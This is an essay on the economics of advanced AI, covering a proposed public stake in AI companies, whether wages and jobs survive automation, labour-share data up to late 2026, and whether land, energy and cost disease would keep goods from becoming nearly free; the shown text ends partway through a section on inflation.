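A government that owns part of an industry earns more when the industry does well. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Under the Sanders bill, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would also cut the yearly payout by $35 billion, or about $100 for every American, and voters would complain to politicians. Two former officials, quoted in Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), raised the same conflict of interest over the federal stake in the chipmaker Intel, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may welcome a public stake as insurance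 against regulation.

Sanders wants the stake so that the public can block harmful decisions. A commission of seven, with at most four from one party, would vote the fund's shares and put its representatives on company boards. The bill would let those representatives put public safety or workers' welfare above profit without fear of a lawsuit. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving office before working for one.

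Those rules cover the commissioners' interests but not those of Congress, which would both write AI law and spend the payout. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, considers regulatory power the main advantage of public ownership. He favours a "golden share", which gives a government special control rights without a large shareholding. It would let the state block a dangerous decision without depending on the company for revenue. But it would pay people nothing, so it cannot replace a universal income.

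### A payout that depends on profits and share prices

According to Roll Call, Sanders said the $1,000 payments would come from company dividends, since the fund would not sell its shares. Every share receives the same dividend, so to send $350 billion to the public, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment that the Congressional Research Service expected in the United States in 2026. Technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and Cameron calculates that a 5 per cent payout is about ten times their typical dividend yield. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. Asked what would happen if that continued, he said "We will see what happens" and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought.

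The fund could raise the cash by selling shares, but the public would gradually give up its control. A fund that started with 50 per cent of the companies and sold 5 per cent of its holding each year would own about 24 per cent after 14 years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept regular sales because they think the fund's stake would be large enough to keep it influential anyway. Avi-Yonah doubts that the sales could continue indefinitely, since the government might eventually have nothing left to sell.

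Falling share prices would reduce the payments too, and AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The bill averages the fund's month-end values over the federal fiscal year, which begins on 1 October, so a fall late in that year would mostly reduce the next year's payment. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion during October and November and stayed there, that year's payment would drop from $1,020 to about $780. The same fall in August and September would cut that year's payment to about $990 and the next year's to about $770. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true of the government's accounts, but a family that relied on the cheque would still lose about a quarter of it.

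Payments from a publicly owned fund can vary widely from year to year. Alaska's oil-funded dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, partly because the state's politicians decide the amount each year. A fund can make payments steadier by paying out less in good years and building a reserve. Tax revenue also falls in a slump, but a government can borrow to keep a tax-funded income at its promised level.

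### Shares that people can sell

Shares that people own outright are easy to lose, because anyone without another income has to sell them to live. Under Altman's 2021 plan, people would receive new shares every year, but how much this helps depends on how fast they sell. Suppose companies hand over 2.5 per cent of their shares each year and recipients sell a tenth of their holdings each year. In the long run, recipients would own about a fifth of the companies just after each handout. If they sold half of their holdings each year, they would own only about a twentieth.

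A state can forbid people to sell their shares, and Trammell and Ho mention limits of this kind. It would also have to stop people from borrowing against the shares, because a lender could otherwise end up with the dividends. Altman recognised in his 2017 proposal that such a scheme needs rules on both transfers and loans.

People who cannot sell or borrow against their shares cannot use them to start a business or pay for an operation. They have only a yearly dividend and a vote, which is close to a basic income that rises and falls with profits. The main advantages over cash are then the vote and the claim on companies that move abroad.

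### Which companies the public should own

AI could transform the economy without making AI companies rich. If several companies sold equally good models, competition would lower prices, and the gains would go to customers and to the companies that used AI to replace staff. A fund that owned only AI companies would then pay little, perhaps while many people were losing their jobs. The Congressional Research Service cites the American canal boom of the 1830s and the British railway boom of the 1840s, when overinvestment in a transformative technology ended in a crash.

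The Sanders bill does not require officials to guess which AI company will win, because its tax applies to every large AI company and to new entrants as they grow. But the tax would miss a bank that used AI to replace most of its staff, and a landowner whose property rose in value with the AI boom. OpenAI's proposed fund would hold companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and Altman's 2021 plan would cover nearly all large companies and land. A broad fund would also be less exposed to a crash in one industry.

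A levy is harder to defend politically if it also covers companies outside the AI industry. Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models from other people's work. That argument doesn't apply to a supermarket chain that uses AI to manage its inventory, so a levy on its shares needs a different justification. Altman's justification is that AI will move income from labour to capital in general, so taxes must shift to capital too.

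## Whether human work would keep its value

Several economists and commentators reject the forecast that AI will move income from workers to owners, which underlies most proposals to share out ownership. In *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the prospect of mass unemployment speculative and sees little point in debating an expensive benefit to address it.

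### Old jobs and new ones

In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers worked on farms. By 1980 only 3.4 per cent did, and factories had hired many of the people whom tractors and fertiliser displaced. Manufacturing employment peaked at 19.4 million in 1979, then fell by a third over forty years while factory output almost doubled. Over the same period, hospitals, restaurants and airlines took on more staff. A 2026 article for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, concludes that every prediction that new jobs would not replace old ones has so far been wrong.

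Machines can add jobs in the trade they enter. When Richard Arkwright invented his cotton-spinning machinery, England had about 7,900 people making cotton textiles. Twenty-seven years later it had 320,000, because cloth had become so cheap that people bought far more of it. The article suggests that AI is doing the same for software, where job listings for engineers roughly doubled between mid-2023 and April 2026. Reason describes a more mixed outcome among translators. Prices fell and customers ordered more translation, but while some translators specialised in legal and medical texts or worked faster with AI, others left the trade.

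The cotton story depends on each machine still needing workers, and AGI would change that. Suppose a machine cuts the labour in a bolt of cloth from ten hours to one, and people buy forty times as much cloth because it is cheaper. The industry then needs four times as many hours of work. If the machine needs no labour, selling more cloth will not create jobs.

The same problem affects the hope that people will move to new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into very small tasks, such as reading a page, judging whether it is any good and deciding what to do next, and describe innovation as recombining these tasks into new jobs. The new job of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of things people already did, such as drafting, reading and revising. Farm workers could become factory workers because they had eyes,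 hands and judgement that no tractor had. A machine with all of those could do the new jobs as well.

The historical record is therefore good evidence only while machines still lack something that people have. They do for now, since humanoid robots cannot yet do assembly work, as Musk has conceded. The Hoover article also considers the possibility that it is wrong, arguing that if AI does destroy a large share of jobs, output will soar and the country could then afford to introduce a universal income. This is close to Amodei's conditional case, which also assumes that the growth would arrive along with the job losses.

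### Work that people want from people

According to the Hoover article, Starbucks has had the technology to replace baristas for years but is pulling back from automation because customers missed the personal touch. Korinek and Suh expect societies to reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even when machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

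This argument gets stronger as the economy grows. If output rose tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on services they want from other people, that tenth would equal all of today's national income, about twice what workers now earn. Workers would be better off than today even though the labour share had fallen to 10 per cent. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that as people get richer they shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education, where a human presence often matters.

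The preference for human work might weaken if machines became much better at it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that knows them perfectly, never gets tired and is as good as the best therapists in the world. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead, or that parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

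Thompson and colleagues reply that spectators pay to see human struggle, so they would not watch a machine run 100 metres in five seconds for the reasons they watch a sprinter. This is true of sport, but sport employs few people, and in most jobs the customer wants the product regardless of who makes it. Someone waiting for a parcel, for example, rarely cares who sorted it. Owners would also hold most of the income in such an economy, so people who worked as performers or companions would depend on what a small group chose to buy.

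### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the speed to depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet rather than something like a separate species. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

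This reasoning is persuasive about hospitals, courts and government offices, where rules and professional habits change slowly, but less so about new businesses, because a company that has never employed accountants has nothing to reorganise. If such companies undercut the old ones, an industry could change faster than any of its existing firms. Slow adoption would give workers longer to earn and governments longer to prepare, but the argument is little guide to what a person's work will be worth once the institutions have adapted.

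### Comparative advantage with few machines and with many

Bourne's main argument is that "comparative advantage doesn't disappear because AI gets better". The economist David Ricardo used comparative advantage to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The better one does best by concentrating on the things in which its lead is largest. On this view, people would keep working even if machines were better than them at every job.

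Suppose a machine can draft 20 contracts or clean four offices in an hour, while a person needs four hours to draft a contract and one hour to clean an office. Machines are scarce enough that a contract still sells for $60 and a cleaning for $30. An hour of machine time earns $1,200 on contracts but only $120 on cleaning, so the owners keep every machine on contracts, and people clean the offices for $30 an hour even though machines clean faster. Cleaning one office would take a machine 15 minutes and cost its owner $300 in lost contracts.

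If factories can build as many machines as anyone orders, and buying, powering and repairing a machine costs $8 an hour, competition pushes prices down to the cost of the machine time.

| | Few machines | Unlimited machines at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a contract | $60 | $0.40 |
| Price of cleaning an office | $30 | $2 |
| Person's hourly earnings from cleaning | $30 | $2 |
| Person's hourly earnings from drafting | $15 | $0.10 |
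| Contracts that an hour of cleaning buys | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hours of cleaning that pay a $1,500 rent | 50 | 750 |

Bourne is right that people keep a comparative advantage, but it does not guarantee them a living. They still have one in cleaning, which pays twenty times as much as drafting, yet nobody will pay a person more than $2 for something a machine does for $2. Comparative advantage determines which job a person takes, while the cost of having a machine do the same job limits the pay.

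The last two rows show why people disagree about whether such a worker is poorer. An hour of cleaning buys ten times as many contracts as before, because machines have made contracts much cheaper. But if rents stay the same, a month's rent takes more hours of cleaning than there are in a month. How well a worker does depends on how much of the household budget goes to things that machines can make.

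The optimistic conclusion therefore requires machine time to stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues give some reason to think it might. The microprocessor performance a dollar buys grew by 48 per cent a year around 2000 but by 8 per cent a year by 2013, as chips approached physical limits. But they also report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, and that more efficient hardware added a further 45-fold gain, for a combined improvement of about a millionfold.

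### The ceiling on wages

Restrepo models an economy in which AGI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. Growth depends on what he calls "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure. The economy can expand without more "supplementary" work, and his examples include hospitality, design and literature.

Restrepo explains why Ricardo's model of trade, in which each country specialises, does not apply to machines and people in bottleneck work. If machines produced all the energy and people did all the nursing, energy output would grow every year and nursing would not, since the number of people is roughly fixed. Nursing would become so scarce and expensive that moving some machines into it would be profitable. He compares this to trade between a small country and a very large one, where the large country makes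 both goods and its costs fix the price of each.

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, a person's wage equals the value of the compute their work saves. If reproducing an hour of a plumber's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce 40 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, the plumber earns $20 an hour. People who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because at a higher wage it would be worth using machines instead. Wages stay above zero as long as compute has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy.

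The labour share then falls towards zero, though on Restrepo's figures the world's computers still have far less capacity than its human brains. He puts present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Researchers estimate that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, so even at the lower figure, eight billion people have roughly 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. Computing capacity would have to double about 16 times to match them. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the human contribution negligible. The comparison assumes that AI needs about as many operations as a brain to do the same work.

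Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. He imagines some of them setting up a zone without it and producing as they used to. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay workers at least as much in total. However, his starting point is an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that pay for a job has tended to fall when machines take over its most expert parts.

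The zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for the land, energy and minerals it needs. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals to the model, growth eventually stalls and wages collapse.

People may also keep some essential work. Robots struggle with movements that people find easy, which is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the model so that some essential physical tasks remain too expensive for machines, or impossible. The labour share then settles above zero as long as compute is finite, because people who do those tasks are scarce. Whether the work of plumbers and nurses keeps its value would therefore depend mainly on robots, and progress in chatbots is weak evidence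 about that.

### Wages that rise before they fall

Partial automation usually raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do while machines do the rest. In Korinek and Suh's model, production needs every task, as a restaurant needs both cooks and waiters, and wages rise until too few tasks are left for people. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which the economy has ten units of capital per worker and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Output per worker and the wage both start at 1.

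| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

For most of the transition to automation, workers receive almost all the gains. Then so many people crowd into the few remaining tasks that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and the wage falls about 85 per cent from its peak, back to its level before there were any machines. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof that workers end up no worse off than in a world without automation, but it would be a catastrophe for anyone used to the peak wage.

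The example exaggerates the speed of the fall because it keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines per worker raise wages again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and wages and output keep rising at about the pace of the past century.
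- If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth is far faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If machines can do everything within five years, growth is faster still and the collapse comes sooner.
- If AI automates many tasks in one burst but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and then recover once there is enough capital for labour to be scarce again.

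The last scenario complicates the argument for both sides, because the collapse in it does not mean that human work is finished. Averages can also mislead. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" may earn ever more while most workers' labor loses its value. They calculate that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

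### Where the income goes

The ownership proposals depend on which owners receive the income that workers lose. Growiec and colleagues separate the machines that act on the world from the cognitive work that directs them. Output is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)), where *K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, *H* is human cognitive work, and *AI* is cognitive work done by software. Production requires both machines and cognitive work. The three cases differ in whether software can replace the human cognitive work.

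| | Physical capital's share in the long run | Human work's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool that people use | Settles between 0 and 100% | The rest | Falls to zero |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Settles between 0 and 100% | The rest | Rises, then falls to zero |
| AI does every essential task alone | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero | May rise sharply, then falls to zero |

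If AI can do some, but not all, essential tasks without people, output grows much more than if AI remains a tool, and the owners of AI may do very well for a long time. But the work that still needs people becomes more expensive, an effect called cost disease, and this eventually gives workers the same share of income as they would have if AI remained a tool. The labour share can therefore fall for years without falling to zero.

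Even if AI can do everything, software's share eventually shrinks, because a company can copy a program at almost no cost but has to build each chip or robot. This suggests that, under proposals to share out ownership, a stake in companies that own data centres and robots would keep its value longer than a stake in companies that only write models.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on wages. Suppose an economy has 100 units of machines and people supply 100 units of instructions. Under the formula Growiec and colleagues offer as an example, with equal weights and inputs that are hard to substitute for each other, output is 100 and workers receive 50. AI then adds 9,900 units of equally good instructions. Output rises to 198, of which the machines' owners receive 196. The remaining 2 goes to whoever supplies the instructions, and people, who now supply one-hundredth of them,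 earn about 0.02. If the owners later doubled both the machines and the AI, output would double and the wage would stay roughly the same.

Workers lose almost everything in this model, whereas in Restrepo's they gain as a group. The difference is that these workers need machines that AI can also operate. Under this assumption, people in Restrepo's zone without AGI would have nothing to work with unless they owned some equipment. Wages therefore depend as much on access to scarce equipment and land as on the intelligence of AI. The first model leaves out any preference for human company and treats people mainly as minds directing machines. Growiec and colleagues note that manual workers may gain for a while, because physical labor may take longer to replace than mental labor.

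### Jobs and pay up to December 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent in April 2026, a level economists long regarded as full employment. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, says in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the labour market slowed during the summer of 2025 but was stabilising by February. Weekly claims for unemployment benefit had dropped to their lowest in decades by early December, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

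The more useful comparison is between occupations that AI could affect a great deal and those it could not. Bourne cites early research by Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but slower hiring of younger workers. This pattern is consistent with employers keeping experienced staff and leaving junior posts empty. An occupation's unemployment rate can also miss the effect, because a graduate who never got a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. Slower hiring has other possible causes, such as high interest rates, and the finding comes from a company that sells AI.

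These figures show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they are much weaker evidence about what comes next. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are close to their peak when machines can do four-fifths of all tasks, so both optimists and pessimists should expect a healthy labour market at this stage. Low unemployment would not prove that work had kept its value either. Growiec and colleagues note that some people may be willing to work for any wage, in which case falling demand for labour would lower pay but leave most people employed.

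The labour share looks worse for workers. International Business Times reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It adds that Americans are not necessarily earning less, because the main cause is profits growing faster than pay. A separate official measure stood at a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The lower figure counts only employees and leaves out what self-employed people earn by working, so the gap between the two does not show a three-point drop in three months.

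The US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Barr said in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was more than twenty years before ChatGPT, too early for AI to have started the decline. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, for instance by raising chipmakers' profits, but a national total doesn't separate its effect from that of trade, weaker unions or the growing power of large companies. The fall from above 60 per cent to about 50 also doesn't show where the decline will stop. All three of Growiec and colleagues' cases allow the labour share to fall for a time, but it reaches zero in only one.

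Forecasts of full automation vary widely, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. Korinek and Suh took their 5-year and 20-year scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. Like Musk in his five-year forecast, Hinton was predicting what AI will be able to do. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so they could accept an early date for AGI and still expect most people to have jobs many years later.

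Wages depend more directly on what it costs to replace a worker. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer-vision systems could already do, such as visual inspection. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would divide a cost by about a million, so some of these tasks must have been extremely expensive to automate at the start. A general-purpose system that could learn new tasks without costly adaptation for each workplace would probably shorten the wait considerably.

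## Whether goods would become nearly free

A worker whose pay had collapsed could still live well if prices fell even further. Altman expects something like this because machines would take over the labour at every stage of production.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) measures how close supply chains are to running without labour. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without people. On 1 July 2026 the highest share in any industry was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The share for electronics, which includes the hardware AI runs on, was flat or falling slightly. AI has not yet pushed enough labour out of supply chains to show up in these figures.

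If automation makes labor nearly free, prices will still include whatever the owners of land, minerals and energy can charge. Competition between robot owners would drive down the price of laying bricks, but it would not create more land next to a railway station.

### What a robot-built house would cost

Suppose a house sells for $500,000, of which $300,000 pays for construction, as in the earlier example, and the rest pays for permits and land. The table shows the house getting cheaper in stages, using invented figures in thousands of dollars.

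| Part of the price | Today | Labour costs a tenth as much | Equipment also costs a tenth, energy and raw materials half | Land then rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building crew | 120 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wages within the cost of materials | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Energy | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw materials | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Equipment | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Permits and fees | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
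| Land | 170 | 170 | 170 | 255 |
| Total | 500 | 302 | 250 | 335 |

Cutting the cost of labour by 90 per cent cuts the price of the house by 40 per cent. Even if construction cost nothing, the buyer would still pay $200,000 for the land. If people then bid up the price of land, the buyer loses much of the savings from automation.

Planning law affects the last two rows of costs as much as geography does. AI could draw the plans and fill in the application, but a city that permits 500 new homes a year would still permit 500. If the city allowed a ten-storey block on the same plot, each flat's share of the land cost would be only $17,000.

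### Cost disease

Altman noticed that televisions were getting cheaper in America while housing, health care and college were getting more expensive. This fits a pattern, known as cost disease, that the economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform Beethoven as it did in 1800, while factories need far less labour to make each shirt. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with shirts.

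Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour, a teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. A shirt costs $2 and a lesson $20. New machines then let the factory worker make 100 shirts an hour, and pay everywhere rises to $40. A shirt now costs 40 cents and a lesson $40, so the price of a lesson has gone from 10 shirts to 100. Workers can still buy a lesson with an hour's pay, and they can buy ten times as many shirts as before, so cost disease makes some things expensive without making working people poorer.

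The objection that human services would stay expensive also depends on rising wages, so it fits poorly with a forecast that wages will collapse. If machines could teach as well as people, lessons would become cheap. If parents insisted on human teachers but machines had taken most other jobs, so many people would want to teach that their pay would fall, and the price of lessons with it. Human services stay expensive only while human labor stays scarce, and then many people still earn a living. The danger is to people with no wage, such as a laid-off clerk who needs a nurse. A universal income that bought the clerk plenty of shirts might buy very few hours of nursing.

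Cost disease explains only part of the rise in prices. American housing is expensive partly because land is scarce and rules limit building, and students at famous universities pay partly for the name on the degree. AI tutors might make teaching nearly free without making that degree any cheaper.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that making some things free would raise total output much less than people expect. He uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-rings brittle, and which better computers would not have saved. Similarly, slow or scarce steps in production, which he calls "weak links", hold back everything that depends on them. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of his argument, quotes his observation that a desk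 computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has since 1870.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the effect. Suppose the state of the economy is frozen except that tasks accounting for a share *s* of output become free and unlimited. Output then rises by a factor of

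(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily the economy can use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is 0, the economy must use things in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry. As *σ* approaches 1, the gain from making even one task free grows without limit. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| What becomes free | Share of output | Output multiplied by, if *σ* = 0.3 | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 0.75 |
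|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, the part done at a computer | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except a few human tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and cite a separate estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. In that range, free software barely matters, and free office work makes the country somewhat richer without making goods in general free. At 0.75, the forecast would be much closer to Musk's. Historical data may be a poor guide to which value applies, because no economy has ever been able to replace nearly all its workers.

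The formula also holds the rest of the economy constant, which understates the gain. If machines took over all the office work, the office workers could move to other jobs. If they were as productive in building, nursing and farming as the people already there, output in those fields would rise by half, and the gain in the middle row would grow from 19 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Most would be less productive than that, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

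The bottom row matters most for a universal income. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for dementia patients at night, teaching kindergarten or rewiring old buildings. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, and *σ* is 0.3, unlimited machines for the other 95 per cent would make the economy 3.6 times as large. But the people doing the remaining tasks would eventually receive almost all the income, and growth would slow to the pace at which they got better at those tasks.

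### How soon prices could fall

If prices halved every two years, as Altman imagines, a fixed income would buy about 41 per cent more each year. At the old rate of 2 per cent more each year, prices would take 35 years to halve.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which machines also help to invent better machines. In one, machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above the old trend. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, which would halve prices relative to incomes about every seven years. Output in this simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

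These results rest partly on a measurement that the two economists call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken over each one. For American business as a whole, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

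People who expect rapid growth mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. At that rate prices would halve relative to incomes about every two years and eight months, close to Altman's pace. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and others also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links.

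Some of those links may be hard to remove even with very capable AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies one, human checking of AI's work. If AI did 99 per cent of the work and human checking made up the rest, output would rise about sevenfold under the formula above with a *σ* of 0.3. Companies could skip the checking to grow faster, but a hospital or airline that did so would risk people's lives.

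Statistics up to mid-2026 do not show a break with the past. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six signs that growth was about to explode, among them faster productivity growth and a rising capital share, and concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve signs every month, including three of his. In July 2026 six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity, and four were mild evidence of a transformation. The other two, the capital share and the share of software and research in companies' assets, were strong evidence. Both continued old upward trends, and the researchers deliberately count the persistence of such a trend as evidence.

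These figures do not rule out falling prices in particular trades, such as translation, but a household that buys no translations gains nothing directly.

### Land, energy and minerals

Musk has promised that everyone can have a penthouse. ECAEF's *Not even robots can make Universal Basic Income work* replies that robots may supply "infinite hands" but not unlimited cement. Cars would still need lithium, cobalt and steel, and data centres would still need power, even if labour cost very little.

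Robots could get round some of this by mining poorer ores that nobody would now pay people to dig out, recycling scrap, and building solar panels and the factories that make them. *Explosive growth from substitution* points to the Industrial Revolution, when new technology made production less dependent on land, which had been the main limit on output. In this account, that change alone could explain the surge in growth, and a switch away from labour could cause a similar one. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses American tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could build a copy of itself. The estimated rate is higher if the economy no longer needs the buildings and services that exist only for its human workers, and higher still if the average factory catches up with the best.

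This is a good reply for energy and most minerals, since their supply depends largely on how much work goes into getting them. But new mines and power plants take time to build, and machines would use much of the new supply. If robots doubled the electricity supply while data centres and factories tripled their demand for it, households would pay more for power. Food takes a lot of energy to grow, process and transport, so it could become more expensive too.

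Anton Korinek, who wrote the wage scenarios with Suh, dislikes the term "post-scarcity" because, to an economist, anything with a price above zero is scarce, and very cheap things still have prices. People in 1800, he suggests, would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be twenty times richer, yet those descendants still worry about bills. Land limited output before industry, and labour has limited it since. Korinek expects the next limit, perhaps energy or rare earths, to be the most valuable thing to own.

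Land near a city centre is harder to replace. Robots can build upwards and faster trains can shorten the trip from distant suburbs, but the number of homes within a short walk of a particular park stays small.

### Positional goods

People want some things partly because others cannot have them. Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called these positional goods and compared pursuing them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Musk's penthouse is an example. Robots could give every family a huge flat with a terrace, but only one family in each tower can live on the top floor.

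Suppose three people with incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $100,000 all want the one flat with a view of the sea, and each would spend up to a quarter of their income on it. The richest gets it for a little over $10,000 a year, just more than the next person would offer. If the state then gives each of them $12,000 a year, the richest still gets the flat but pays a little over $13,000, and the extra $3,000 or so goes to the building's owner.

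The scarcity of goods such as sea views and top-floor apartments matters less if people have plenty of everything else, because nobody needs these goods to be healthy. People can also compete for status in thousands of separate contests, from chess to growing leeks, instead of all competing for the same apartment. Scarcity is more serious when a good both confers status and meets a need. Families bid against one another for homes near a good school partly because the other schools are unsafe or teach badly. If AI tutors and better-paid staff made every school good, some of that bidding would stop.

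### What two households would pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that machines cut the price of everything they can make by 90 per cent, while rent and other costs tied to land rise by 50 per cent. A poor household that spends half its budget on these land costs gains far less than a rich household that spends a quarter.

| Yearly spending | Poor household | Rich household |
|---|---|---|
| Land-bound costs, before | $15,000 | $50,000 |
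| Goods machines can make, before | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Total before | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Land-bound costs, after | $22,500 | $75,000 |
| Goods machines can make, after | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Total after | $24,000 | $90,000 |
| Change in the cost of the same life | −20% | −55% |

Any household that had spent more than about 64 per cent of its budget on land would have to pay more to live as it did before. The poor household would be better off if its income held up. If it lost its wages and received only Altman's $13,500, it could not pay the rent, though the money would buy its usual food, clothes and gadgets nine times over.

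Rents might also rise by more than half. Suppose every tenant in a city still has $30,000 to spend and the number of flats has not grown. Tenants who now need only $1,500 for everything else could bid rents up to $28,500, and landlords would collect the whole benefit of cheap goods. A land tax could recover some of that money for the public. Tenants could also leave more easily than now, because people living on a universal income do not need to be near an employer. Those who moved to a town with plenty of empty plots would keep most of the gain from cheaper goods.

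### Musk's claim about inflation

Musk claims that output will grow faster than the money supply, and that this will prevent inflation. The reasoning is sound for average prices, provided money changes hands at about the same speed. If the money supply grows by 5 per cent and output by 10 per cent, average prices fall by about 4.5 per cent.

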